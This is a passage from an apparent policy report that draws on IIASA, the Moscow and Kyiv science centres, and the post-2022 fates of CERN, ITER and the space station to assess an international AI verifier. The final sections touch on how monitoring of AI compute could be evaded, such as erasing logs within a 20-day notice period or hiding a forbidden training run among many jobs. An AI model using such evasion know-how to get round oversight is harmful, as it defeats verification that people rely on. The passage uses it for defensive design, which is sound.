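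RAINS also relied heavily on official statistics, but rivals would build a verifier because they did not trust each other's reports. The negotiators had a second model, from Imperial College London, but it used IIASA's cost figures, so comparing the two models could not reveal a mistake in those figures. Two versions of a verifier would need separate inputs as well as separate code.

The case is weaker evidence about Cold War rivals than it first appears. The model dealt with Europe, the American government had stopped paying for IIASA before the project began, and the 1994 agreement came after the Soviet Union broke up. McDonald considered the institute a success but found little evidence that the mutual understanding its researchers gained had systematically influenced any member government's policy.

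### Russian and American membership since 2022

Russia remained a member of IIASA after invading Ukraine. In April 2022 IIASA highlighted a letter in *Nature* that called it a mistake to suspend all scientific collaboration with Russia. The Russian Academy of Sciences was still the country's member organisation in November 2026, according to IIASA. The Ukrainian academy has also stayed, and IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a council member from each. Iran and Israel are members too, and as of 2025 the institute had places each year for up to three postdoctoral researchers from Iran and two from Israel.

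IIASA's income from members fell 22 per cent, from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025. Its accounts do not break down payments by member, so they do not show whether Russia, still listed as a member, contributed. Staff accepted temporary measures to save money, and China agreed to double its dues from 2026. Dues now provide about 27 per cent of the institute's income, and most of the rest comes from research contracts and grants.

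The United States also remains a member and has given the institute a five-year grant. The National Academy of Sciences was still the American member at the end of 2025, but the institute's web page *United States of America* now lists the NSF. When the White House objected in 1982, the member was a private academy and could hand the membership to another private academy. The NSF is a government agency, so a future administration could order it to leave.

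## Science centres for former Soviet weapons scientists

The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv were much less equal than IIASA. One side supplied nearly all the money and had the right to inspect how the other side's scientists spent it.

### The fear of 1992

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Many weapons scientists went months without pay, and Western governments worried that Iran, North Korea or terrorist groups would hire them.

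The fear had some basis. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the episode but adds that nobody knew how many of his colleagues had gone to countries that worried the West.

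US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow on 17 February 1992. The parties signed its founding agreement that November, but the Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify it. Diplomats arranged to apply the agreement provisionally from March 1994, and the centre was still working on that basis 18 years later, according to its first director (Schweitzer 2012, *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*). The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) opened under an almost identical agreement, which took effect in July 1994. The European Union later replaced Sweden as one of the STCU's funders.

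### A grant from proposal to audit

One ISTC project developed airborne lasers that detect pipeline leaks. A team with this kind of idea at a Russian weapons institute had to follow a procedure in the centre's March 1994 statute, which appears in the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996).

The team sent the centre's executive director a proposal listing the participants, site, costs and expected results. The director forwarded it within five days to the Russian government, which had to agree in writing before the board could consider it. If the government did not reply within 30 days, the director notified the board, but silence did not count as consent. In its written agreement, the government also had to promise the centre the access it needed for audits, and the institute had to promise the same.

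Scientific advisers appointed by the parties reviewed the proposal at the same time. Each adviser could commission up to three outside reviews and had 30 days to respond. Within 45 days of submission, the director either sent the proposal to the board or discussed changes with the team. The board normally had at least another 45 days to study it, then had to consider it at its next meeting. Since the board met at least four times a year, a proposal that met every deadline would take roughly three to six months.

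Once the board approved the project, the institute signed a contract with the centre. The institute could not make a profit, and it could charge overheads of no more than 10 per cent of direct costs other than equipment and travel. If the laser project spent $200,000 on pay and materials, $80,000 on equipment and $20,000 on travel, the institute could charge at most $20,000 in overheads. The centre could pay scientists individually, in foreign or local currency, and Russia could not tax the payments. Paying scientists directly probably made it harder for managers to divert the money.

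The centre, or any government on the board that was paying for the project, could audit it on 20 days' notice. The contract listed which rooms, equipment, documents, data systems and staff the auditors could examine. The institute could close off everything unrelated to the project. It had to keep its records, and make them and its staff available, for up to two years after the work ended. If the institute broke the contract, the funder could demand all its money and equipment back, though the institute could appeal to the board.

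The institute normally owned any invention from the work. The funding government was entitled to an exclusive, free licence to use it commercially in its own territory.

### Who could vote on what

The four founding parties of the Moscow centre (the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities) had one vote each, and the board took most decisions by consensus. But Article VI of the founding agreement gave Russia and the other former Soviet states no vote on grants (National Research Council, *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center*, 1996). The Ukrainian centre has the same rule for any state eligible to receive grants (National Research Council, *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine*, 1996).

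| Question at the Moscow centre | Each funding party | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, operating budget, director, new members | Could block | Could block |
| A grant for work in Russia | Could block at the board | Could refuse consent beforehand; no vote at the board |
| Visits and audits | Could inspect projects it paid for | Had to admit inspectors; institutes could shield unrelated areas |
| Ending a project for breach of contract | Could end projects it paid for | No equivalent right |
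| Leaving the centre | Six months' notice | Six months' notice |

Russia could therefore keep foreigners out of any institute by refusing consent, but it could not direct money to an institute that a funder disliked. Both sides could veto any Russian project, but at different stages. The other former Soviet states that joined later had a weaker position. They shared one board seat, which rotated each year, and the state holding it could not vote on applications from the rest.

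Russia contributed to the Moscow centre mostly as its host, providing the building, utilities, security and vehicles, and paying its own nationals on the staff. The other parties supplied the project money that gave them the right to inspect.

### Money, projects and people

By December 2007 the ISTC had funded 2,578 proposals worth $785.2 million, with 69,218 participants (Gerber and Ball, 2008, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*). The average project thus involved about 27 people and cost about $305,000, or $11,300 per participant, including equipment and travel. The annual budget had passed $70 million by 2001, but foreign contributions for projects had begun to decline by 2003.

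The centre's current director gave much larger totals in an October 2025 presentation, with more than 4,700 projects, 85,000 scientists and about $1.5 billion (Angelieva (2025), in *Kazakhstan*). These totals include the centre's work since it left Russia. The Ukrainian centre has allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

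Many participants were never weapons scientists, because a team only had to include some. Schweitzer put the number of former weapons scientists in the ISTC's work at more than 30,000. The totals also don't show how many of them left weapons work permanently. A physicist could spend a year on pipeline lasers and then return to designing warheads in the same building.

### Did the grants make scientists less willing to leave?

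The best evidence comes from a survey that the US State Department funded to evaluate the ISTC. Between November 2002 and January 2003, the Russian polling firm ROMIR interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. It deliberately included a high proportion of ISTC applicants, and Gerber and Ball weighted the answers to correct for this. Half the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied.

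About 21 per cent of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The Wilson Center reported that the figure was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the rest. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

The 13-point gap is large, but it probably overstates what the grants achieved. The ISTC chose projects partly on merit, and a scientist good enough to win a grant probably had better prospects in Russia or the West and less reason to consider working in a country such as North Korea. Ball partly answered this objection by pointing out that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, although both groups had won a competition. But Russian grants tended to be small, and winning a foreign one may have required contacts abroad that the other scientists lacked.

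The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, and the 602 respondents all worked at "open" institutes, which combined civilian and military research. The abstract of *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) calls them "WMD scientists", which is too strong. In 2004 the researchers reached 600 people in 11 closed biological institutes, but they had to let the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews, and few people would tell a colleague they were considering working for North Korea. Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their 2008 analysis, though they noted that the answers on the subjects it covered were very similar to the other respondents' answers.

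Even if the grants did halve the number of willing scientists, 12 per cent of 10,000 grant recipients is still 1,200 people. The National Academies warned in a 1996 assessment of the ISTC that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) noted that in July 1998 Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

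Other critics thought the money had helped the wrong institutions. Laboratory officials in Russia and Ukraine told American congressional investigators, who were examining similar US Energy Department programmes, that foreign grants had helped them recruit and keep staff. In 2008 Congress discovered that some institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, argued that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the ISTC did, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1bln Aid for Weapons Program*. He may be right about some of them, but the grants were meant to keep scientists in their own countries, and in the early 1990s those scientists usually worked at weapons institutes.

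### Why Russia left

Arms Control Wonk (2010) reported that President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree on 11 August 2010 withdrawing Russia from the ISTC, and that he gave no reason. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's creation, later said "the mission has been accomplished". By then Russia had almost $500 billion in foreign currency reserves and no longer needed the centre's funding.

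Russia was also concerned about its status. In December 2009, eight months before the decree, Lev Ryabev, Russia's representative on the board, told American diplomats that the 1992 agreement in effect labelled Russia a proliferation threat. A leaked cable, US Embassy Moscow's *ISTC Governing Board in Moscow Approves Working Group on Transformation* (2009), described this stigma as a serious problem for the Russian government. The foreign ministry opposed the centre in its existing form and stayed away from its fifteenth-anniversary celebrations that week.

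The United States wanted to turn the centre into a platform for cooperation "among equal partners", and proposed a joint statement to ease Russia's embarrassment. The European Union objected to the wording because the legal basis for its funding was that Russian scientists needed redirecting to civilian work, and it could not easily declare that they no longer did. The funders also feared that reopening the 1992 agreement would lose them its tax exemptions. Russia had confirmed those exemptions only orally the year before, according to US Embassy Moscow's *ISTC Governing Board in Moscow Approves Statement on Transformation*. The board settled for a working group to discuss the centre's future, and Medvedev signed his decree the following summer.

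Security was probably another reason. Schweitzer recounted that Russian officials told their partners the country no longer needed foreign aid programmes that reached into its national security establishment. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that Russia's security service and the FBI had both long worried that scientists working together might accidentally reveal secrets.

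Schweitzer thought the most decisive factor was that nobody in the Russian government would champion the centre. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that had been its patron, was by then more interested in commercial business. His explanation fits with the others, because an official who defended the ISTC would have had to defend foreign inspections and a humiliating treaty to keep money that Russia could now find elsewhere.

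Russia's departure took almost five years. In 2011 the centre still had 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million, and its director hoped to wind them down gradually. Russia was willing to complete those that already had funding, but only after Rosatom's export committee had approved them, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board*. The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* notes that the records of the centre's work in Russia went to two Russian archives.

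### The two centres today

The remaining parties replaced the 1992 agreement with a new one. Its preamble, in the text held by the Austrian Parliament, cites a UN Security Council resolution that forbids all states from helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

The ISTC now does mostly ordinary civilian science. The ISTC says its board approved three Japanese-funded projects in December 2025. One, in Kazakhstan, studies how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. The other two, in Tajikistan and Armenia, are about making hydrogen from sunlight and from farm waste.

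The Ukrainian centre organises training for biological, chemical and nuclear emergencies in countries such as Moldova and Albania, according to Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations*. American representatives attended its September 2025 board meeting, which approved $16.2 million in funding for that year.

Less than four months later, on 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Ukrainian centre and 65 other international organisations. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not list the ISTC. It directs American agencies to withdraw as soon as possible, but the Ukrainian centre's agreement requires six months' written notice to the other parties. If the State Department sent that notice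 in January, American membership ended in July. The centre is losing one of its two main donors, though the European Union still funds it.

### When one side pays and the other is inspected

Russia, which was under inspection, left the Moscow centre, and the United States, one of the funders, decided to leave the Ukrainian one. Both decisions were easy because neither country would lose much by leaving. A government that accepts inspections in exchange for money has little reason to continue once it no longer needs the money, and a donor can stop paying when its priorities change.

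The Moscow centre nevertheless ran projects in Russia for about twenty years, though Schweitzer had predicted in 1992 that it would last ten. Its access rules helped because institutes knew in advance what auditors could see, so they could protect the rest. An AI verifier's inspectors would need similar rules, but with much shorter notice. Auditors can still trace misspent money after waiting 20 days, but in that time a data centre could finish a forbidden training run and erase the logs.

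The harder problem is that the ISTC's donors and recipients had an unequal relationship. The United States and China would each suspect the other of cheating, and neither needs the other's money. China would probably not accept American inspectors in its data centres unless Chinese inspectors could enter American ones on the same terms. The agreement would also have to avoid naming one side as the source of the danger. The ISTC's partners found such a label hard to remove when one donor's budget law depended on it.

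## What happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 strained every facility that Russia and Western countries shared. CERN wound down its work with Russian institutes over the following 33 months, and two German research companies suspended theirs within weeks. Russia remained a full partner in ITER and the International Space Station. Because all these projects faced the same shock, comparing their outcomes should help explain why some partnerships last.

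### CERN: an agreement allowed to lapse

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russia had earned its observer status by contributing to the Large Hadron Collider.

At an extraordinary meeting on 8 March 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes, but it left existing work alone. In June the council said it intended to end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022). It also promised to keep watching events in Ukraine, which left it room to change its mind.

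CERN's agreement with Russia would renew automatically unless CERN gave notice by the end of May 2024. The council voted on 15 December 2023 to end it. Russians who already held CERN passes in the summer of 2022 could keep working until the agreement expired, but CERN issued no new passes. The experiments therefore had more than two years to hand over the Russians' work to others.

The vote may have been close. CERN does not disclose its members' votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, originally a T-invariant article, cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. CERN then had 23 member states, so a two-thirds majority required 16 votes. If the report is right, at most 17 states voted in favour, and two more abstentions would have preserved the agreement.

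Fewer than 1,000 people lost their access, because several hundred of the Russian group belonged to an institute at Dubna that has its own agreement with CERN. Many of those who lost access had lived near Geneva for years and would also lose their visas. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. CERN gave priority to people in that position and to those it needed to run the accelerator and the experiments. Physics Today reported that about 90 people found posts at European or American institutes.

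The rule was based on scientists' employers, not their nationality, so a Russian physicist with a job in Hamburg could continue working as before. Roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses, and departing scientists stayed on the author lists for the same period.

The direct cost to CERN was modest. Russia had been due to pay 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards maintaining and operating the experiments, and to supply equipment worth 50 million francs for accelerator and detector upgrades. CERN's annual budget is more than a billion francs. The equipment Russia had already delivered, including detector parts, stayed in place. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, believed that colleagues had taken over the departing scientists' knowledge in most cases, but said that "science will suffer" in some.

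### The quarrel over author lists

A paper from one of the large detectors can list thousands of authors and their institutes. After the invasion, Ukrainian physicists and some of their colleagues refused to be listed alongside Russian institutes. Several leaders of those institutes had publicly backed the war. Other physicists objected to punishing scientists who had no say in the war, some of whom had signed an open letter against it.

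For about a year the experiments released papers online without author lists and withheld the final versions from journals. In spring 2023 they compromised by agreeing to list Russian scientists by name, but to replace the name of their institute with a note saying that they belonged to an institute with a CERN cooperation agreement.

The physics collaborations had finished their analyses and agreed on the results, but a disagreement over whose names should appear on the papers delayed formal publication for months. A joint body that had to put every member's name to a finding about treaty compliance could expect longer delays, because its members would also be arguing about the finding itself.

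### Why the Dubna institute kept its agreement

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is at Dubna, about 130 kilometres north of Moscow. JINR is legally an intergovernmental organisation, though Russia provides most of its funding. CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)* lists 18 member states. One of them, Bulgaria, also belongs to CERN. CERN and JINR have worked together since 1957.

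CERN's council suspended the institute's observer status in March 2022 and stopped CERN scientists from sitting on the institute's committees. The cooperation agreement was due to renew automatically in January 2025. On 20 June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end it, three short of the two thirds needed, according to T-invariant in Meduza. T-invariant's sources said a similar vote failed that March, when Germany's abstention decided the result.

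Dubna's agreement survived in large part because it renewed automatically, so eight members who voted against termination or abstained were enough to save it. If continuing had required a two-thirds vote, the agreement would have ended, since at most ten members could have voted to continue.

Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of one of the detector teams, argued that the institute's international status was a façade. She noted that nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees came from Russia, and that it worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western or Japanese sanctions. Ukraine's representative on the council, Borys Grynyov, warned of spies. Vladimir Putin strengthened their case by holding a meeting at Dubna a week before the June vote. Supporters such as Hannes Jung, a retired German physicist, wanted to keep one channel open for after the war. Both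 arguments had merit, since the institute gave Russian physicists a lawful way to stay at CERN but also depended heavily on the Russian state.

In practice, CERN limited its cooperation with JINR. The measures its council took in March 2022 "remain in place", according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Existing projects may continue, but CERN and JINR may not start new ones.

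Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre, further limited Russian access to CERN by forbidding his staff and those of associated institutes to seek a Dubna affiliation as a way back. He called the return of Russian specialists from CERN "a gift". Grigory Trubnikov, the director at Dubna, however, told his scientific council in September 2025 that Russian organisations had never refused to cooperate (JINR, *РЕЗОЛЮЦИЯ 138-я сессия Ученого совета ОИЯИ*, 2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with Kovalchuk's ban, which is the better guide to what his employees could do.

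Trubnikov also said that CERN had tightened the terms. For about half a year it let scientists take part if they had a Dubna affiliation alongside another one, but since July 2025 it has required them to be affiliated fully with Dubna. The list of participants is frozen as it stood in 2023, so the institute cannot replace a physicist who retires or bring in a student. Its scientific council nevertheless backed further work on three of CERN's detectors from 2026 to 2030. If the agreement renewed for the usual five years, it will expire in January 2030, and by then the group will be older and smaller. Dubna physicists are meanwhile preparing for a large collider that China may build.

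### ITER: a member that nobody can expel

Three weeks after the invasion, Jan Panek, a European Commission official responsible for nuclear energy and ITER, told a European Parliament committee that the ITER agreement had no provision for excluding a signatory (Science|Business, *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project 'not an easy subject'*, 2022). By then, Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists had called for a ban on Russia.

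The text of the agreement, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), supports his account. A party may leave, or all the parties together may end the agreement, but no clause allows them to expel a member. Adding one would take an amendment ratified by every party, including Russia. Under the disputes article, a member can ask the chair of the council to mediate, with a meeting within 30 days and a report within about 60 more, but the mediator can only recommend a solution.

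Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties to a treaty can also agree unanimously to suspend or end it with a state that has seriously breached it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was unlawful, but it did not breach the ITER agreement, and Russia kept sending parts. Any such decision would also have needed the agreement of China and India, which had not condemned the invasion.

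European governments therefore had to decide how to fit ITER into their sanctions. When Panek spoke, no EU sanctions covered fusion technology. In April 2022 the EU banned support for Russian public bodies under EU and Euratom programmes, but exempted cooperation under the ITER agreement and intergovernmental cooperation on space. Panek had suggested that Europe could at least stop buying from Russian companies for its own share of the reactor, which would have reduced contact without affecting Russia's membership.

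Russia kept delivering parts. A prototype of the dome at the bottom of the reactor chamber had arrived in December 2021, before the invasion. In November 2022, Russia shipped a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across from St Petersburg, which reached the site in February 2023. Russian factories also make switchgear, the heavy conductors called busbars, and the resistors that absorb energy if a magnet has to shut down suddenly, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Rosatom built a plant at Glazov that could make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year.

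Russia had already supplied some of what ITER needed from it. The Glazov plant had finished its superconductor years before the invasion, and Russia could not take back material built into the magnets. Japan makes the same kind of microwave tubes as Russia, so the other members could probably have replaced the remaining parts, but this would have taken a new contract and several more years, and they have not tried. In 2025, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how to end ITER's reliance on Russia. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state could leave only by its own choice. According to ITER, Russia still had its seat when the council met that November.

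### The space station: threats without a notice

On the day of the invasion, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would prevent the space station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept the station in orbit. In early April he said that normal relations would return only when Western governments lifted their sanctions.

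The crews' conduct was much more ordinary. Russian media had circulated a video that joked about leaving the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei in orbit, but he came home on schedule on 30 March 2022, in a Soyuz with two Russians. One of them, Pyotr Dubrov, now commands the station.

The two sides' actions were most contradictory in July 2022. On the 4th, Roscosmos published pictures of three cosmonauts on the station with the flags of Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked the agency. On the 14th, NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to fly some of each other's crew without payment. The Kremlin replaced Rogozin as head of Roscosmos the next day. On the 26th, his successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". NASA said it had received no official word.

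Article 28 of the main agreement (Government of Canada text) lets any partner state leave at any time with at least one year's written notice. If Russia had given notice on the day Borisov spoke, it could have left in July 2023. It never gave notice, and in April 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

Exchanging seats soon proved useful. In December 2022 the Soyuz that had brought Frank Rubio, an American, to the station lost its coolant. Until a replacement arrived in February, NASA kept a place ready for him in an American capsule in case the crew had to evacuate. Russia gained a similar reason to value the exchange in November 2025, when a launch damaged its pad for crewed flights at Baikonur.

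Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov announced in July 2026 that the station would operate until 2030, but the two sides had signed nothing and he could not say when they would, according to Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). The same report described the crew that flew on 14 July as the last under the 2022 seat agreement. On 3 August, NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, told reporters that the agencies normally arranged these flights a year to eighteen months ahead, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

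Bakanov then announced on 28 October that the exchanges would continue to 2030 and said the Americans had asked for this, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*. In November, NASA spokesman Joshua Finch confirmed that the flights would continue and said they kept people on board who were properly trained for maintenance and spacewalks, according to Govorit Moskva's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*. Finch's quoted words give no end date, but the headline of Galkin (2026), *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*, gives 2030.

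The date for ending the station's operation is still open to negotiation. In July, according to The Moscow Times, the office of Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, described a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030. By October Manturov was talking to the other partners about running the station until 2032, and Finch saw no technical obstacle to continuing past 2030. The two agencies also disagreed about air leaks on the ageing station, but they still discussed common technical standards for the separate stations that each hopes to build.

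### What the rules allow a partner to do

| | Space station, Article 28 | ITER, Article 26 | CERN's agreement with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may leave | Any partner state | Any party except Euratom, the host | Either side |
| When | At any time | After the first ten years, so since October 2017 | At the end of a five-year term |
| Notice | At least one year | Until the end of the financial year after the one in which notice is given | At least six months |
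| Obligations after leaving | Liability and protected data; the partners try to negotiate the rest | Full share of construction, and of dismantling if the reactor is running | Planned contributions stopped |
| Can the others remove a partner? | No procedure | No procedure | Yes, by declining to renew |

The notice period for leaving ITER depends on when in the year a government gives notice. A government that gave notice in the first week of January 2027 would remain a member for almost two years, until the end of December 2028. If it gave notice in the last week of December 2027, it would leave on the same day, after only a year.

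Money deters withdrawal more than time does, because a member that left ITER would have to keep paying for construction without a vote on how the others spent its money. The space station's agreement sets no comparable exit charge, and it specifies what must happen to the hardware only if Canada leaves. Canada would have to give the United States the drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep using the Canadian robotic arms, and the two governments would negotiate compensation.

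The agreement contains no such clause for Russia, although the station needs Russian engines at least as much as it needs Canadian robotic arms. The United States owns Zarya, but Russia owns the attached service module and would still own that module after leaving. The partners would have one year to agree on who could use the module's engines, with no fallback if they failed to agree.

### Two German companies with Russian shareholders

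The European XFEL, an X-ray laser 3.4 kilometres long near Hamburg, has been open to researchers since 2017. FAIR, an accelerator centre in Darmstadt, is still under construction. Each belongs to a German limited company whose shareholders are research bodies from the partner countries. Russia contributed about 27 per cent of the XFEL's construction cost, more than any country except Germany, and Kovalchuk's Kurchatov Institute held Russia's shares. Russia was also the second-largest contributor to FAIR, through Rosatom.

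Russian shareholdings in the XFEL and FAIR companies did not protect Russian scientists' place in the research. In early March 2022 the XFEL announced that it would sign no new agreements with Russian institutions and would suspend existing ones, according to Science|Business. Germany's research ministry had frozen scientific cooperation with Russia, and FAIR suspended its own. Both companies could stop the joint work without changing the shareholdings, because shares carry a claim on a company's assets and a vote at its meetings but do not guarantee scientists access to the facility.

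The XFEL was complete, so Germany and the other partners already had most of what Russia had promised to build. FAIR was in a worse position because an institute in Novosibirsk was responsible for one of its storage rings, and much of the equipment had yet to arrive. The partners have since planned to open FAIR with a smaller first stage. Rising costs would probably have forced some reduction anyway, but losing Russia's contribution increased the shortfall.

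### Does mutual dependence preserve cooperation?

A popular explanation for the station's survival, that neither side could run it alone, fits less well when the comparison extends beyond ITER and CERN. It seems to fit those two because ITER needed Russian parts and CERN could manage without them.

ExoMars is the most awkward of these cases. The European Space Agency (ESA) had built a Mars rover that was due to launch in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. Although ESA depended on Russia for both, it suspended the cooperation in March 2022 and ended it that July, which delayed the launch to 2028. Yet ESA and Roscosmos remained partners on the space station. IIASA is the opposite case, because its Russian member has stayed even though there is no shared machine.

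| Project | Russia's legal status in early 2022 | Physical dependence | Ease of replacing Russia | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, Russian institutes | Observer with a cooperation agreement | Low | Fairly easy | Cooperation ended in November 2024 |
| CERN, Dubna institute | Separate intergovernmental partner | Low | Fairly easy | Agreement kept, no new participants |
| ITER | Member | Considerable, though many parts had arrived | Slow and expensive | Still a member |
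| Space station | Partner owning its modules | High on both sides | Very hard in 2022, somewhat easier now | Operation to 2030 announced |
| European XFEL | Shareholder | Low after construction | Easy for the machine, harder for the money | Agreements suspended in 2022 |
| FAIR | Shareholder | Considerable | Slow and expensive | Cooperation suspended, smaller first stage planned |
| ExoMars | Partner by agreement between agencies | High for Europe | Six years' delay | ESA ended cooperation |
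| IIASA | Member through its academy | None | Only dues to replace | Still a member |

Dependence was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to last. The outcome seems to have depended on whether a sudden break would destroy something both sides valued, including lives, and not just on how many parts each supplied. Europe lost time and money, but it could store its rover and build a new landing platform. The station's partners had people aboard a structure weighing more than 400 tonnes that would eventually fall if nobody raised its orbit.

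Even this version of the explanation does not fit the years after 2022 well. American cargo craft have since raised the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down. The United States needs Russian engines less than it did, but it has agreed to more years of cooperation. Habit may be part of the reason, and rebuilding the partnership's arrangements would make little sense for a station with only a few years left.

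Legal form is the main rival explanation. Other members usually removed Russia or let its agreement lapse where they could, and Russia stayed where they lacked that power. Dubna fits this explanation because its opponents had a majority but not the two thirds they needed. However, the rules did not decide every case. The agencies chose to extend the exchange of seats, which would otherwise have ended, and CERN's council chose to end an agreement with Russia that would otherwise have continued.

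The two explanations are also hard to separate, because dependence helps produce the legal form. A state that supplies essential hardware can insist on a seat and a veto before it signs. ITER's founders wanted every member to need the others, and they also provided no way to expel a member. Nobody can tell from ITER alone which of those choices kept Russia in.

Politics inside each organisation also mattered. Ukraine has been an associate member of CERN since 2016, and its representative could lobby the governments that held votes. It is not a member of ITER or a partner in the space station. Most of CERN's voting members were European states that had imposed sanctions on Russia, while the ITER council also included China and India.

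A last possibility is that Russia stayed wherever keeping it did governments little political harm. Few voters follow ITER, and its European members have faced little more than parliamentary questions. But ending the cooperation at CERN also did little political harm, and the council ended it. This explanation would fit any outcome unless someone could measure in advance how much political harm a government would suffer from keeping Russia and from removing it, and nobody has done so for these cases.

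Eight projects are too few to choose between explanations that overlap this much. The projects are also not independent, since many of the same European governments made the decisions and all were responding to one war. On balance, the evidence supports the modest claim that the prospect of a sudden, shared loss makes governments slower to end cooperation, and that rules against expulsion give them a reason not to try to expel a partner.

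Relying on Russia left its partners open to threats even though the partnership held. Rogozin could threaten that the station would fall on the United States or Europe only because they relied on Russian engines, and he did so within hours of the invasion. A state that supplied an essential part of an AI verifier could make a similar threat just before a finding against it.

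## Where these precedents fail as models for an AI verifier

The organisations that kept working with Russia after 2022 run experiments, build a reactor or model pollution. None of them exists to judge whether a member has broken a treaty, which would be an AI verifier's whole purpose. They are a reasonable guide to only some of the consequences of that difference.

### Results that nobody outside can repeat

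In December 2015 the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider both reported a faint excess of photon pairs, a possible sign of an unknown particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. By the following August the experiments had collected several times as much data, and the excess had vanished. The false alarm took up theorists' time but did little other harm.

A false alarm from the verifier would mean wrongly accusing a government. Suppose the verifier checks 200 data centres every month and wrongly reports a breach once in every 1,000 checks. It would make 2,400 checks a year and raise two or three false alarms. If one real breach occurred every five years and the verifier caught it, about 12 of every 13 alarms would still be false. Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce so strong a signal less than about once in 3.5 million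 tries. They can wait years for the data to meet that standard, but a state that fears its rival's next training run cannot wait that long.

A researcher who doubts a measurement made at SESAME can also take the sample to another synchrotron and repeat the experiment. The logs behind a verifier's finding contain the accused state's secrets, so a government that doubts the finding cannot send the logs to another laboratory. An accused state also has to show that something did not happen, which is harder than showing that it did. Harack and colleagues list this burden among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

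The problem shrinks if the verifier makes narrower claims. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system it is building around a rack of Nvidia chips. Devices on the network record what goes in and out, and a trusted computer repeats some of the work. If a data centre's operator claims to be only answering users' questions, the repeated answers should match the recorded ones. If a state had disguised 1 per cent of its jobs, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake. But a forbidden training run could be one job among many thousands, so inspectors would have to sample by computing time rather than by job.

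Both rivals could repeat a calculation like this inside a sealed enclosure to settle a dispute. That would not work for a dispute about an AI model's judgement of whether two training runs belonged together, because running the same model on the same logs would repeat any error it had made.

### Faults that do not show

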